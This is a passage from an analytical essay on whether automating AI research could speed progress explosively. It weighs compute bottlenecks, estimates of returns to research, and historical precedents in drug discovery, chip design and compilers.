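How much a shortage of chips would slow automated research depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1 / (1 − θ), so a θ of −1 corresponds to a σ of 0.5. Extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of computing power if σ is above 1, but it soon adds little if σ is below 1.

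Suppose labour and experiment compute are equally important at first, and a laboratory changes only its labour. Its effective research effort becomes:

| σ | Labour cut to a hundredth | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.35 | 4.6 | 35 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

Cotra's assumption that software progress rises with the square root of labour matches the second row. If the third row is right, AI could multiply research labour a hundredfold and still only double research effort.

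Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of four companies: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected figures on staff numbers, pay, chip rental prices and training runs from 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then looked at how companies responded when computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If a 1% fall in the relative price of computing leads a company to use over 1% more computing power per employee, σ is above 1.

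Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour and computing power substitute for each other easily. But an experiment that was large enough in 2016 might be too small to reveal anything useful about a model from 2024. So they made a second estimate, in which the input that matters is the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models. This estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

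The same history produces both results because the price of computing fell while the price of a full-sized experiment rose. If computing becomes half as expensive but the largest models need ten times as much of it, a full-sized experiment costs five times as much. Over the decade, salaries made up a shrinking share of the companies' spending. When research inputs are measured in raw computing power, the companies bought more computing as its price fell, as we would expect if it could replace staff. They also spent more on full-sized experiments even as these became more expensive, which fits the idea that they couldn't do without them.

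Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of full-sized experiments each company could run therefore never changes in their data, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different ratio for the same company and year, with experiments using nine times as much computing power as final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would not affect the estimates if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

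The baseline result is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of computing. A value below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes.

In later work with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare the results. This would be expensive, though AI agents could stand in for some of the people. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but a lot from doubling both, the bottleneck would probably be strong.

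### The slow corporation

Without good data, some forecasters have turned to a thought experiment. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 essay, imagines three companies with the same total computing power but very different amounts of labour. It measures computing power in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
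| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Typical for a leading AI company | A mixture, including some of the best | All among the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing power, in chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each think 50 times as fast as a person. They experience a calendar year as 50 years, and their chips seem to run very slowly. SlowCorp is how NormalCorp would look to them.

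Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve very little in its week. The essay's guess is that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in at most a tenth of its year. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least 10 times, and the essay's best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks computing power would hold AutomatedCorp back has to explain why having much less labour would slow progress so much when having much more would speed it up so little.

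One possible explanation is that companies already balance the two. The essay gives the example of a wheat farm, which would lose most of its crop with a hundredth of the water but would gain little from 100 times as much. In the table of research effort, if σ is 0.5, cutting labour to a hundredth divides research effort by about 50, but multiplying labour by 100 only doubles it. The two effects are equal only if σ is 1. So a sceptic can agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

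The essay replies that AI research has never stayed near one particular balance. Between AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, and 2025, the computing power available for research grew more than ten-million-fold, and progress continued. The essay also imagines aliens who work 50 times more slowly than people. They could use the wheat argument to conclude that human researchers would hardly outperform them, and they would presumably be wrong. The essay argues that there are no grounds for expecting the benefits of speed to run out at the human level without a specific reason.

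A critic in the discussion below the essay replied that the relevant input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, and that this number did not grow ten-million-fold. Whitfill and Wu's estimates differed because of this distinction. The growth in computing power shows that researchers can use more of it as their models get bigger, but not what happens when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

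SlowCorp may also seem worse than it should for reasons that don't apply to AutomatedCorp. It has 625,000 chips per employee, and its staff have never worked that way. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have automated most of its experiments. A week is also short for people, who need time to get started. For this reason, the essay suggests giving SlowCorp two weeks. It also allows for the difficulty of coordinating a large staff by making SlowCorp only five times smaller than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp is 50 times larger. These adjustments are sensible, but the result still depends on guesses about companies nobody has seen.

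AutomatedCorp also assumes that AI can do all of the research. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* questions this, since much of AI research consists of looking through data, building up intuitions and occasionally committing to a large training run on a hunch. It was responding to AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research eventually goes more than 100 times as fast. A reader who finds the scenario plausible replied that it already accounts for this kind of work. In the scenario, automating only the engineering speeds up research about five times, and the larger gains come after AI has also mastered the rest. The reader thought five was too high and expected about three. Both sides therefore agree with Jones that partial automation has limited effects, but they disagree about how long the remaining tasks will take to automate.

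### Ways around a shortage of experiments

A laboratory with plenty of labour but too few chips can try to learn more from each chip, most obviously by running smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth of the normal size predicts the results for a full-sized one, the laboratory can run 1,000 experiments with the computing power it would have used for one. As Whitfill and Wu point out, a fixed advantage like this raises the limit that chips place on research but does not remove it. Research would escape the limit only if AI kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

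More efficient algorithms have a similar effect only if the laboratory is aiming for a fixed level of ability. If training becomes twice as efficient, such a laboratory can run twice as many experiments with the same computing power. But a laboratory that wants the most capable model it can train will put the gain into that model, and a full-sized experiment will use as much computing power as before. In the slow-corporation essay's scenario, algorithms have improved enough by the time AutomatedCorp exists that it could train a model roughly equal to GPT-4 in a week on 100 chips.

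AutomatedCorp could also build smaller models. The essay's author suggests in the discussion that it could aim for a training run about a thousand times smaller than the largest possible. The company would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which might be worth it if research on the smaller models went many times faster. The critic objects that some discoveries need a capable model. Researchers could have run any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, without discovering how to train a model to reason, because those models were too weak to learn it. This is a serious problem for methods not yet invented, which may need models too large to train cheaply. It matters less for improving known methods, because small models become capable enough to test them as algorithms improve.

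Laboratories can also choose their experiments more carefully. If one experiment in 50 leads to a useful improvement and better judgement raises that to one in ten, a laboratory gets five times as many improvements from the same chips. Perfect judgement could bring at most a 50-fold gain in this example, unless each improvement also became larger. Cheap labour can save computing power during the experiments too. Suppose half of all training runs fail, and agents who watch them constantly can stop the failures after a tenth of the planned time. The laboratory then needs 45% less computing power for the same results.

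Savings like these are hard to capture with a fixed list of tasks like the one in Jones's model. If labour were almost free, a laboratory might routinely assign ten researchers to study the results of one small experiment, which nobody does when labour is expensive. It might also replace some experiments with theory or with a closer study of old results. The companies that Whitfill and Wu examined had ten years to adapt to cheaper computing. A laboratory whose labour multiplied within a year would have much less time, although its new AI researchers could help it reorganise.

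The limit on experiments also depends on how companies use their chips. Interconnects notes that Meta used only 16,000 of its 400,000 chips to train its Llama 3 models. Most of a company's computing power may go to serving customers, and managers could move some of it to research. Interconnects argues that companies would make serving customers a much lower priority if a little more computing power for research brought extremely rapid progress. A large shift of chips from customers to experiments would be a sign that laboratories had found far more useful work for their AI researchers than their existing research chips could support.

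## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than research grows

A laboratory with plenty of chips and AI researchers could still slow down if each improvement took more work than the last, as happens in most fields. But if AI does the research, each improvement also adds to the research labour available for the next one. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether the labour or the difficulty grows faster.

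### How much research it takes to keep growing

The best-known measurements come from four economists, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who modelled bottlenecks.) The journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), has the same main findings. They define

research productivity = yearly growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

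"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of male college graduates. If such a graduate earns $100,000, a company that spends $10 million on research has 100 effective researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. If research productivity stayed constant, the same number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth every year.

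Research on computer chips has grown fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or about 35% growth a year. By 2014, keeping this up took 18 times as many effective researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen 18-fold. Depending on whose spending counts, the figure ranges from eight on the narrowest measure of the industry's research to 26 on the widest.

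American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. Research on better corn seed grew 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. It fell only 12-fold if research on pesticides and other crop protection is included. On this wider measure, research productivity for cotton rose 1.3% a year.

Bloom and colleagues compared drug companies' research with the number of new drugs that American regulators approved. Research effort rose ninefold from 1970 to 2014, while research productivity fell fivefold. They also compared clinical trials of cancer treatments with the years of life saved by falling cancer deaths. In 1985, more than eight years of life were saved per 100,000 people for each published trial. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But it had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas can get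 easier to find for a while before they get harder.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research productivity for the whole American economy by dividing growth in total factor productivity (how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) by research effort. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, yet total factor productivity now grows more slowly than it did then. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years.

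### Objections to the measure

*Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review of the debate for the OECD, found more agreement about the data than about what they mean. Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Between 1980 and 2008, American agricultural research stayed roughly level, and corn yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Since yields started at about 100 bushels, annual growth fell from 1.5% to about 1%. Measured by percentage growth, research had become a third less productive, though farmers gained as much extra corn each year as before.

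A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also asked why percentage growth should be the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might have been a more accurate title for their paper. But percentage growth is the right benchmark for AI, because if software becomes 10% more efficient to run, the same chips can run 10% more AI researchers, whatever the starting level.

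Another objection is that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel, whom Clancy cites, argue that inventors moved on from breeding faster horses to making cars. Three of the measures include gains from new technologies. Years of life saved include the effects of any treatment, old or new, a company's sales can grow because of a new product, and total factor productivity covers the whole economy. Research productivity fell on all three, but these broad measures also reflect changes that have little to do with research. For example, a company can sell more by entering a new market, and part of the recent slowdown in American productivity came from people spending more on services and moving house less often.

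Alternatively, researchers may have got worse while ideas stayed equally easy to find. The blog Nintil raises this possibility for chip companies, especially Intel. If only Intel's research counts, research productivity fell 347-fold instead of 18-fold. This comparison is a bit unfair to Intel, which did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and grew enormously afterwards. Clancy lists broader explanations of this kind, such as an ageing scientific workforce and companies' retreat from basic science. These explanations matter here because AI researchers would face any shortage of easy ideas, but not necessarily the problems of human institutions.

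### When AI outruns the difficulty

The idea production function shows how fast research has to grow. Economists often write β (beta) for 1 − φ, so that a higher β means ideas get harder to find more quickly:

dA/dt = c · A^(1−β) · R^λ

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the efficiency of AI software, A, doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Then R = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the formula and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the software:

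(dA/dt) / A = c · k^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the exponent is positive, and software grows faster as it improves. If λ is less than β, growth slows down. The ratio of the two is

r = λ / β

so progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. At exactly 1, software keeps doubling at a constant rate.

Forethought illustrates this with a computer that runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computer can run two researchers. Suppose each doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling then takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing, and r is about 0.63.

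Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. Two researchers write the three papers for the second doubling in 1.5 months, and four researchers finish the third doubling in just over one month. Here r is about 1.7. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. If every later doubling followed this pattern, the software would improve without limit within eight months.

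The table shows the same calculation for other values of r, with λ at 1 and a first doubling that takes 30 days.

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40 days | 54 days | 73 days | 98 days | 296 days |
| 1 | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | 150 days |
| 1.4 | 25 days | 20 days | 17 days | 14 days | 105 days |
| 3 | 19 days | 12 days | 8 days | 5 days | 73 days |

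Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. In the first row, software becomes 32 times better in under ten months. Forethought thinks the best AI systems now improve by roughly that much in a year, including the gains from extra chips.

The value of r cannot stay above 1 forever, because what software can do on a fixed set of chips must have some limit. Forethought sees no good reason to expect this limit to be only slightly above human ability. People were merely the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science and are unlikely to be the cleverest possible.

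### Where other fields stand

Bloom and colleagues assumed that λ is 1, so r is 1/β for each of their estimates. They give no β for medicine because they didn't measure medical progress in percentages. The crop figures in the table include only research on better seed, and the company figures cover American firms over three decades.

| Field | Yearly fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
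| Computer chips | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Companies, by market value | 9.2% | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Companies, by sales | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Companies, by number of employees | 14.5% | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Cotton | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Whole economy | 5.3% | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Soybeans | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Corn | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |

Chips are far above the threshold, companies are close to it, and crops and the whole economy are well below it. Counting research on crop protection raises the figures for corn, soybeans and wheat, but only to between 0.22 and 0.27.

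Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, although chips have a much higher r. Strong demand for better chips led companies to keep expanding their research, so they used up the easier ideas very quickly. According to Forethought, Davidson also estimated a high r for computing hardware, at about 7 in general and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though both figures may be too high.

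These numbers depend on what counts as a doubling. Suppose an engineer measured progress in chips by the width of a transistor instead of the number of transistors that fit on a chip. Halving the width makes room for four times as many transistors, so one doubling on the engineer's scale is two on the usual one. The same history would give an r of 2.5 instead of 5. The threshold of 1 has its special meaning only if doubling the technology also doubles the research input, which may be roughly true of AI software but clearly isn't of corn. The table therefore doesn't show which fields would take off if someone automated them.

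### The argument from universal diminishing returns

Nearly every field has had diminishing returns to research, and some people argue that AI therefore can't accelerate itself. Clancy found few exceptions to the rule that steady percentage growth takes more and more research, and several of those ended at least a decade ago.

Progress can speed up even as ideas get harder to find. Falling research productivity shows that β is above zero, but self-acceleration requires only that β is below λ, so both happen when β lies between zero and λ.

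Chips show how wide this gap can be. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold, while the research needed to keep it doubling on schedule rose 18-fold. Research input would have far outpaced the difficulty if it had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, but people did most of the research, and the number of engineers doesn't double when chips get twice as good. Better chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, but AI could take over a growing share of the whole research process, which Chan and colleagues see as the main difference between AI and earlier technologies that helped to improve themselves.

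Human population growth may be a precedent for acceleration despite diminishing returns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that population growth has sped up greatly over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. In Kremer's model, better technology supported more people, and more people had more ideas. This loop weakened when richer societies began to have fewer children. AI could restore it, because a laboratory can copy an AI researcher whenever it has a chip to run the copy on.

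Estimates of r from AI itself are more relevant than estimates from other fields, which measure progress in different units. A more careful sceptic could still argue that r is probably below 1 for AI because it is well below 1 for crops and the whole economy. This argument is better because it uses the right quantity, but chips, the technology in the table most similar to AI software, have the highest r.

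### Estimates for AI software

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compared the rate of improvement in several kinds of software with the growth rate of the number of researchers. Forethought reports that the paper's central estimates of r were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best use of limited resources), 1.4 for image recognition (with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

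Forethought also made a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. This gives an r of about 4, but programmers and graduates are a poor measure of how many people were trying to improve those algorithms.

All of these estimates leave out some of the ways AI improves, such as better tools for a finished model and entirely new abilities. After allowing for them, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power grew every year while they made past improvements, and it would not grow in a software-only acceleration. Both adjustments are judgement calls, and the final range spans the threshold.

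Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), measured research by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models were between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% range for language models was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The ranges for the other two fields were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so r could be above or below 1 in each.

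Chan and colleagues calculated what these estimates would imply if AI did all the research and nothing else held it back. They averaged the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that the first doubling would take 4.5 months, about the recent pace. After about 17 months, AI would be improving ten times as fast as it does now.

The 17-month estimate depends on a λ of 1.40, and Ho and Whitfill consider exponents above 1 unrealistic. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers never duplicated one another's work and also made their colleagues more productive. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio r is more reliable than λ and β are separately. But r determines only whether progress speeds up, and how quickly it does so also depends on λ. With the same r, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months if λ were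 1 and about 44 months if it were 0.5.

### What papers and staff numbers miss

Researchers in one field often use ideas from another. The transformer, the design behind most language models, relies on shortcuts that let information skip some of a network's layers, and Ho and Whitfill point out that this idea draws heavily on work on image recognition. Counting only papers about language would miss that work, but including every paper about images would add a great deal of research that never helped language models.

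Papers also provide little information about the people who train models inside companies, or the computing power they use, so Ho and Whitfill made another estimate from OpenAI's figures for 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They weighted computing at two thirds, based on a guess about its share of research spending. With that weighting, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about 3-fold a year. This gives an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

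This estimate is also incomplete, because it omits research at universities and other companies whose ideas OpenAI uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise r.

The result also depends heavily on the assumed speed of software progress, which nobody has measured well. The same OpenAI figures would give an r of 1.2 if efficiency doubled every six months, as Forethought estimated, or 1.6 if it doubled every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues used. Ho and Whitfill assumed a constant pace, though they suspect that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

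It isn't clear which kind of efficiency to measure. Existing estimates mostly use training efficiency, the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability. But the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how much computing a model needs after training. Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows whether r is similar for the two. They also suggest that using more efficient training to build a more capable model could be worth more than running extra copies, since even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

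The growth of computing power probably makes past estimates too high. Researchers had new and larger machines every year, and they could look for the easy improvements at each new size. Chan and colleagues cite *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) for the example of the transformer, which brings large gains in large training runs but fairly small gains in small ones. If computing power had stayed the same, the transformer would have looked like a much smaller advance.

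Ho and Whitfill also show how far r could fall if AI increased only labour. With labour at one third of the weight, doubling it raises total research input by 26%, so they divide every estimate by three. The figure for language models drops from 1.9 to about 0.6, and the one based on OpenAI to about 0.3. Under this assumption, the original r would have to be above 3 for progress to speed up. That seems too pessimistic if better software also reduces the compute that experiments need, so the same data can support either conclusion about whether progress would speed up.

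### How explosive an acceleration could be

In the standard formula, any r above 1 eventually leads to infinite progress in a finite time. Nobody expects this to happen literally. Ord argues that even the mathematics depends on a particular assumption, that the speed of progress rises as a power of A. (Ord also uses the letter r, but for 1 + λ − β. It has the same threshold of 1 but usually a different value.)

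If the speed of progress is f(A), then the time it takes to go from the starting level A₀ to infinity is

∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to infinity

This time is finite if f(A) = A², for example, but infinite if f(A) = A · log(A). In the second case, progress still accelerates and eventually overtakes any exponential, but it stays finite at every date.

Ord thinks the most important missing quantity is the generation time, which is how long it takes for one AI system to produce a better one and for that system to start work on the next. Suppose each generation takes six months, and successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256. After two years, AI would be more than 30,000 times better. But progress would remain finite, because only a limited number of generations fit into any period. It could become infinite only if the generations kept getting shorter quickly enough, as they did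 in Forethought's example with the papers.

Training and testing a new system will always take some time. Ord therefore expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth would probably end when laboratories could no longer shorten the time between generations of systems. This limit makes the most extreme forecasts less likely, but finite growth could still far exceed what institutions can handle.

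These models may also underestimate AI, because in most of them AI researchers become cheaper and more numerous but never more intelligent. Ord calls this a labour explosion. A laboratory could use some of that labour to make its AI more intelligent, and presumably would whenever that brought faster progress.

### Measuring r directly

A laboratory could measure r by keeping its chips fixed, asking a team of people or AI agents to improve a training method, and recording how much work each doubling in efficiency took. If each doubling took less than twice as much work as the last, r would be above 1. This is more practical with agents because a laboratory can start many identical teams from the same point and see how much their results vary.

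Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and they propose several experiments. One is to assign computing budgets to researchers at random, to see how much a shortage of chips slows their work. Another is to test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in much larger ones.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much software progress comes from better data. Experimenters could train models with old and new methods on old and new data, and see which change made more difference. If most of the gain came from data, they would consider a software-driven explosion less likely, although AI can also improve data by filtering it or writing new problems.

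The main difficulty is that very few organisations have the computing power to test whether a method works at the largest scale, which takes as much as one of the largest training runs. Companies could help at less cost by publishing figures they already have. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring them to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would replace the guess behind the two-thirds weight for computing.

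The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to measuring r. METR roughly estimates that a further 1% improvement costs $2,500, but calculating r also requires knowing how that price changes as the record improves. If contestants eventually double the present efficiency and METR repeats its estimate, a new price of $5,000 would mean that r is 1, assuming λ is 1 and wages are unchanged. A price of $3,500 would put r at about 2, and a price of $10,000 would put it at 0.5. The result would apply only to one small model, and r could be different for the large models that companies sell.

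## What happened when parts of research were automated before

Measuring r directly would take new experiments, but people have automated parts of research many times before. In drug discovery, chip design, programming and the study of proteins, software or machines took over steps that used to need a lot of skilled labour. The records of these fields show how much cheaper each step became, whether the whole effort sped up, and where people put the time and money they saved.

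### Cheaper chemistry and fewer drugs per dollar

A company looking for a new drug usually starts with a protein involved in a disease. It tests many chemical compounds against the protein, improves the most promising ones, tries them on cells and animals, and then runs trials on people. The early steps became much cheaper in the second half of the twentieth century. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) lists some of the gains. In the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let a chemist make perhaps 800 times as many compounds a year. Testing a collection of compounds against a protein later became ten times cheaper, and DNA sequencing is over a billion times faster than in the 1970s.

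Over the same period, drug companies got less for their research spending. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a hundredfold fall in all. American regulators kept approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, but each one took far more research. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues named the decline in drugs per dollar Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues found only a fivefold fall in drug research productivity, partly because their data start in 1970 and they count researchers instead of dollars.

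The 2012 paper proposed four main causes. New drugs have to improve on the good ones that already exist, regulators have become more cautious, companies got into the habit of adding staff and money, and researchers relied too much on testing huge numbers of compounds against single proteins. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell now gives most weight to competition from existing drugs. When a patent expires, other companies sell the same drug for about a tenth of the price. These cheap copies made up a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up over 90% today. A good existing drug for high blood pressure makes a new one worth much less, though no harder to discover. So companies turn to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has had the least success.

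Scannell and Bosley argue that cheaper testing helped so little because the quality of a test usually matters more than the number of compounds a company puts through it. They measure quality by predictive validity, the correlation between a compound's score in the test and its eventual result in patients. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks compounds perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

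In the model, test scores and true results both follow a bell curve, and the company takes only the highest-scoring compounds further. Suppose one compound in 100 would work in patients. The table shows what share of the chosen compounds work if the company tests 1,000 or 10,000 for each one it chooses.

| Correlation between test and patients | Best 1 in 1,000 | Best 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
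| 0.4 | 14% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 91% |

With a correlation of 0.4, testing ten times as many compounds raises the success rate from 14% to 21%. With a correlation of 0.1, the extra tests are almost useless. Improving the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 raises the success rate from 14% to 23% with no extra tests. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would consider a change of 0.1 too small to notice.

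Several mediocre tests in a row don't make up for the lack of an accurate one. In an easier example, where one compound in ten would work, finding one good drug takes about 14 compounds with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9, but 70 with three successive tests that have correlations of 0.6. The three tests also let more failures through.

Scannell and Bosley think that the available tests have become worse on average because the best ones were no longer needed once they had helped find good drugs. Tests on animals with bacterial infections, for example, predicted very well which antibiotics would cure people. Once companies had found those antibiotics and the patents had expired, there was little money in looking for more. The diseases that remain are mostly those that no laboratory test imitates well. Doctors in the 1950s and 1960s also tried new drugs on patients much more freely,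 which was probably very productive but would horrify people today.

This part of the explanation is still a hypothesis. Companies never measure most of these correlations directly, because they would have to give patients the compounds that failed the tests. But it fits the evidence that failed projects account for most of the cost of a new drug, and that candidates fail in trials more often than they did in the 1970s. As of 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer drugs in human trials, chosen with laboratory models that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. Companies profit more from making more compounds than from working out which ones to try, because a company can patent a new compound, but its competitors can copy what it learns from a better test.

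The decline stopped around 2010, and yearly approvals have since roughly doubled. Each new drug now suits fewer patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. Scannell again attributes the improvement to better tests, since researchers can build a fairly realistic laboratory model of a disease caused by a single faulty gene.

It isn't clear that the recovery will last. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a novel drug above $3.5 billion and reports that efficiency has recently been stable after five decades of decline. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity* estimates that the return on large companies' research rose from 4.3% in 2023 to 7.0% in 2025. Without GLP-1 drugs, which include the new obesity treatments, the 2025 figure would be 2.9%.

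### Software that designs chips

Computer chips are the closest precedent for a technology that helps design its successor, because engineers design each generation with software that runs on the one before. In 1971, Intel's engineers laid out the 2,300 transistors of the company's first microprocessor largely by hand. Software then took over parts of the work one by one. Simulators predicted how a circuit would behave before anyone built it, and layout programs placed the components and routed the wires between them. From the late 1980s, engineers could write a description of what a chip should do and have a program turn it into a circuit.

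Designers became far more productive, but chips grew even faster. Frank Vahid and Tony Givargis, in their 2002 textbook *Embedded System Design*, give these industry figures for a leading chip:

| | 1981 | 2002 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on the chip | 10,000 | 150 million | 15,000-fold |
| Transistors per designer per month | 100 | 5,000 | 50-fold |
| Months of designers' work | 100 | 30,000 | 300-fold |

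Designers' productivity grew by about 21% a year and the size of chips by about 58%. Engineers called the difference the design productivity gap.

The last row overstates the work because it counts every transistor as newly designed. Designers reuse blocks from earlier chips and fill much of the space with memory, which repeats one small pattern. The industry's 2001 technology roadmap, which allowed for savings like these, estimated that a chip for a handheld computer cost $15 million to design and would have cost $342 million without the improvements in design methods since 1993. These figures come from a cost model, since nobody designed the same chip with the old methods.

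The cost of designing a chip still rose, because companies' bigger designs added more to the cost than automation saved. The consultancy International Business Strategies estimated in 2018 that a chip made with the then-new 5-nanometre process would cost about $540 million to design, including the software that runs on it. That was roughly ten times as much as for a chip made with the 28-nanometre process of a few years earlier.

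A growing part of the effort in chip design went into checking. If a chip has a mistake, the company may have to manufacture it again, which takes months. In surveys by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, a typical project spends more than half of its time on verification, which means showing that the design does what it should. In 2022, only about a quarter of projects got a working chip on the first attempt.

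This automation didn't make chips improve faster. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years both before and after the new software arrived. That number depends mainly on how finely factories can print transistors, and printing them more finely took separate research. Design software let designers keep up with the factories. Without it, factories could have printed chips that nobody could afford to design, and progress would probably have slowed.

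This is some evidence that progress in a technology doesn't have to accelerate once the technology helps design itself, though people still did most of the work.

### Compilers and automatic differentiation

Early programmers had to spell out every instruction. To multiply two numbers and add a third, they told the computer to fetch the first number, multiply it by the second, add the third and store the result. A compiler produces these instructions from a single line that looks like algebra. IBM released one of the first successful compilers, for the language Fortran, in 1957. John Backus, who led the project, later recalled that programming and debugging had made up as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer.

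IBM credits Fortran with cutting the number of statements in a program about twentyfold. Programmers' productivity rose by less. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, Fred Brooks estimated that high-level languages in general had raised it at least fivefold. Programmers still had to work out what a program should do and find out why it failed. Brooks argued that these difficulties are part of the problem itself, and that a tool that removed only the other difficulties could not make programming ten times faster unless they took up more than nine tenths of the work.

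By 1975, coding was already a fairly small part of a large software project. Brooks's rule allowed a third of the schedule for planning, a sixth for coding and half for testing. On that schedule, a twelve-month project would still take ten months if a tool made coding instantaneous.

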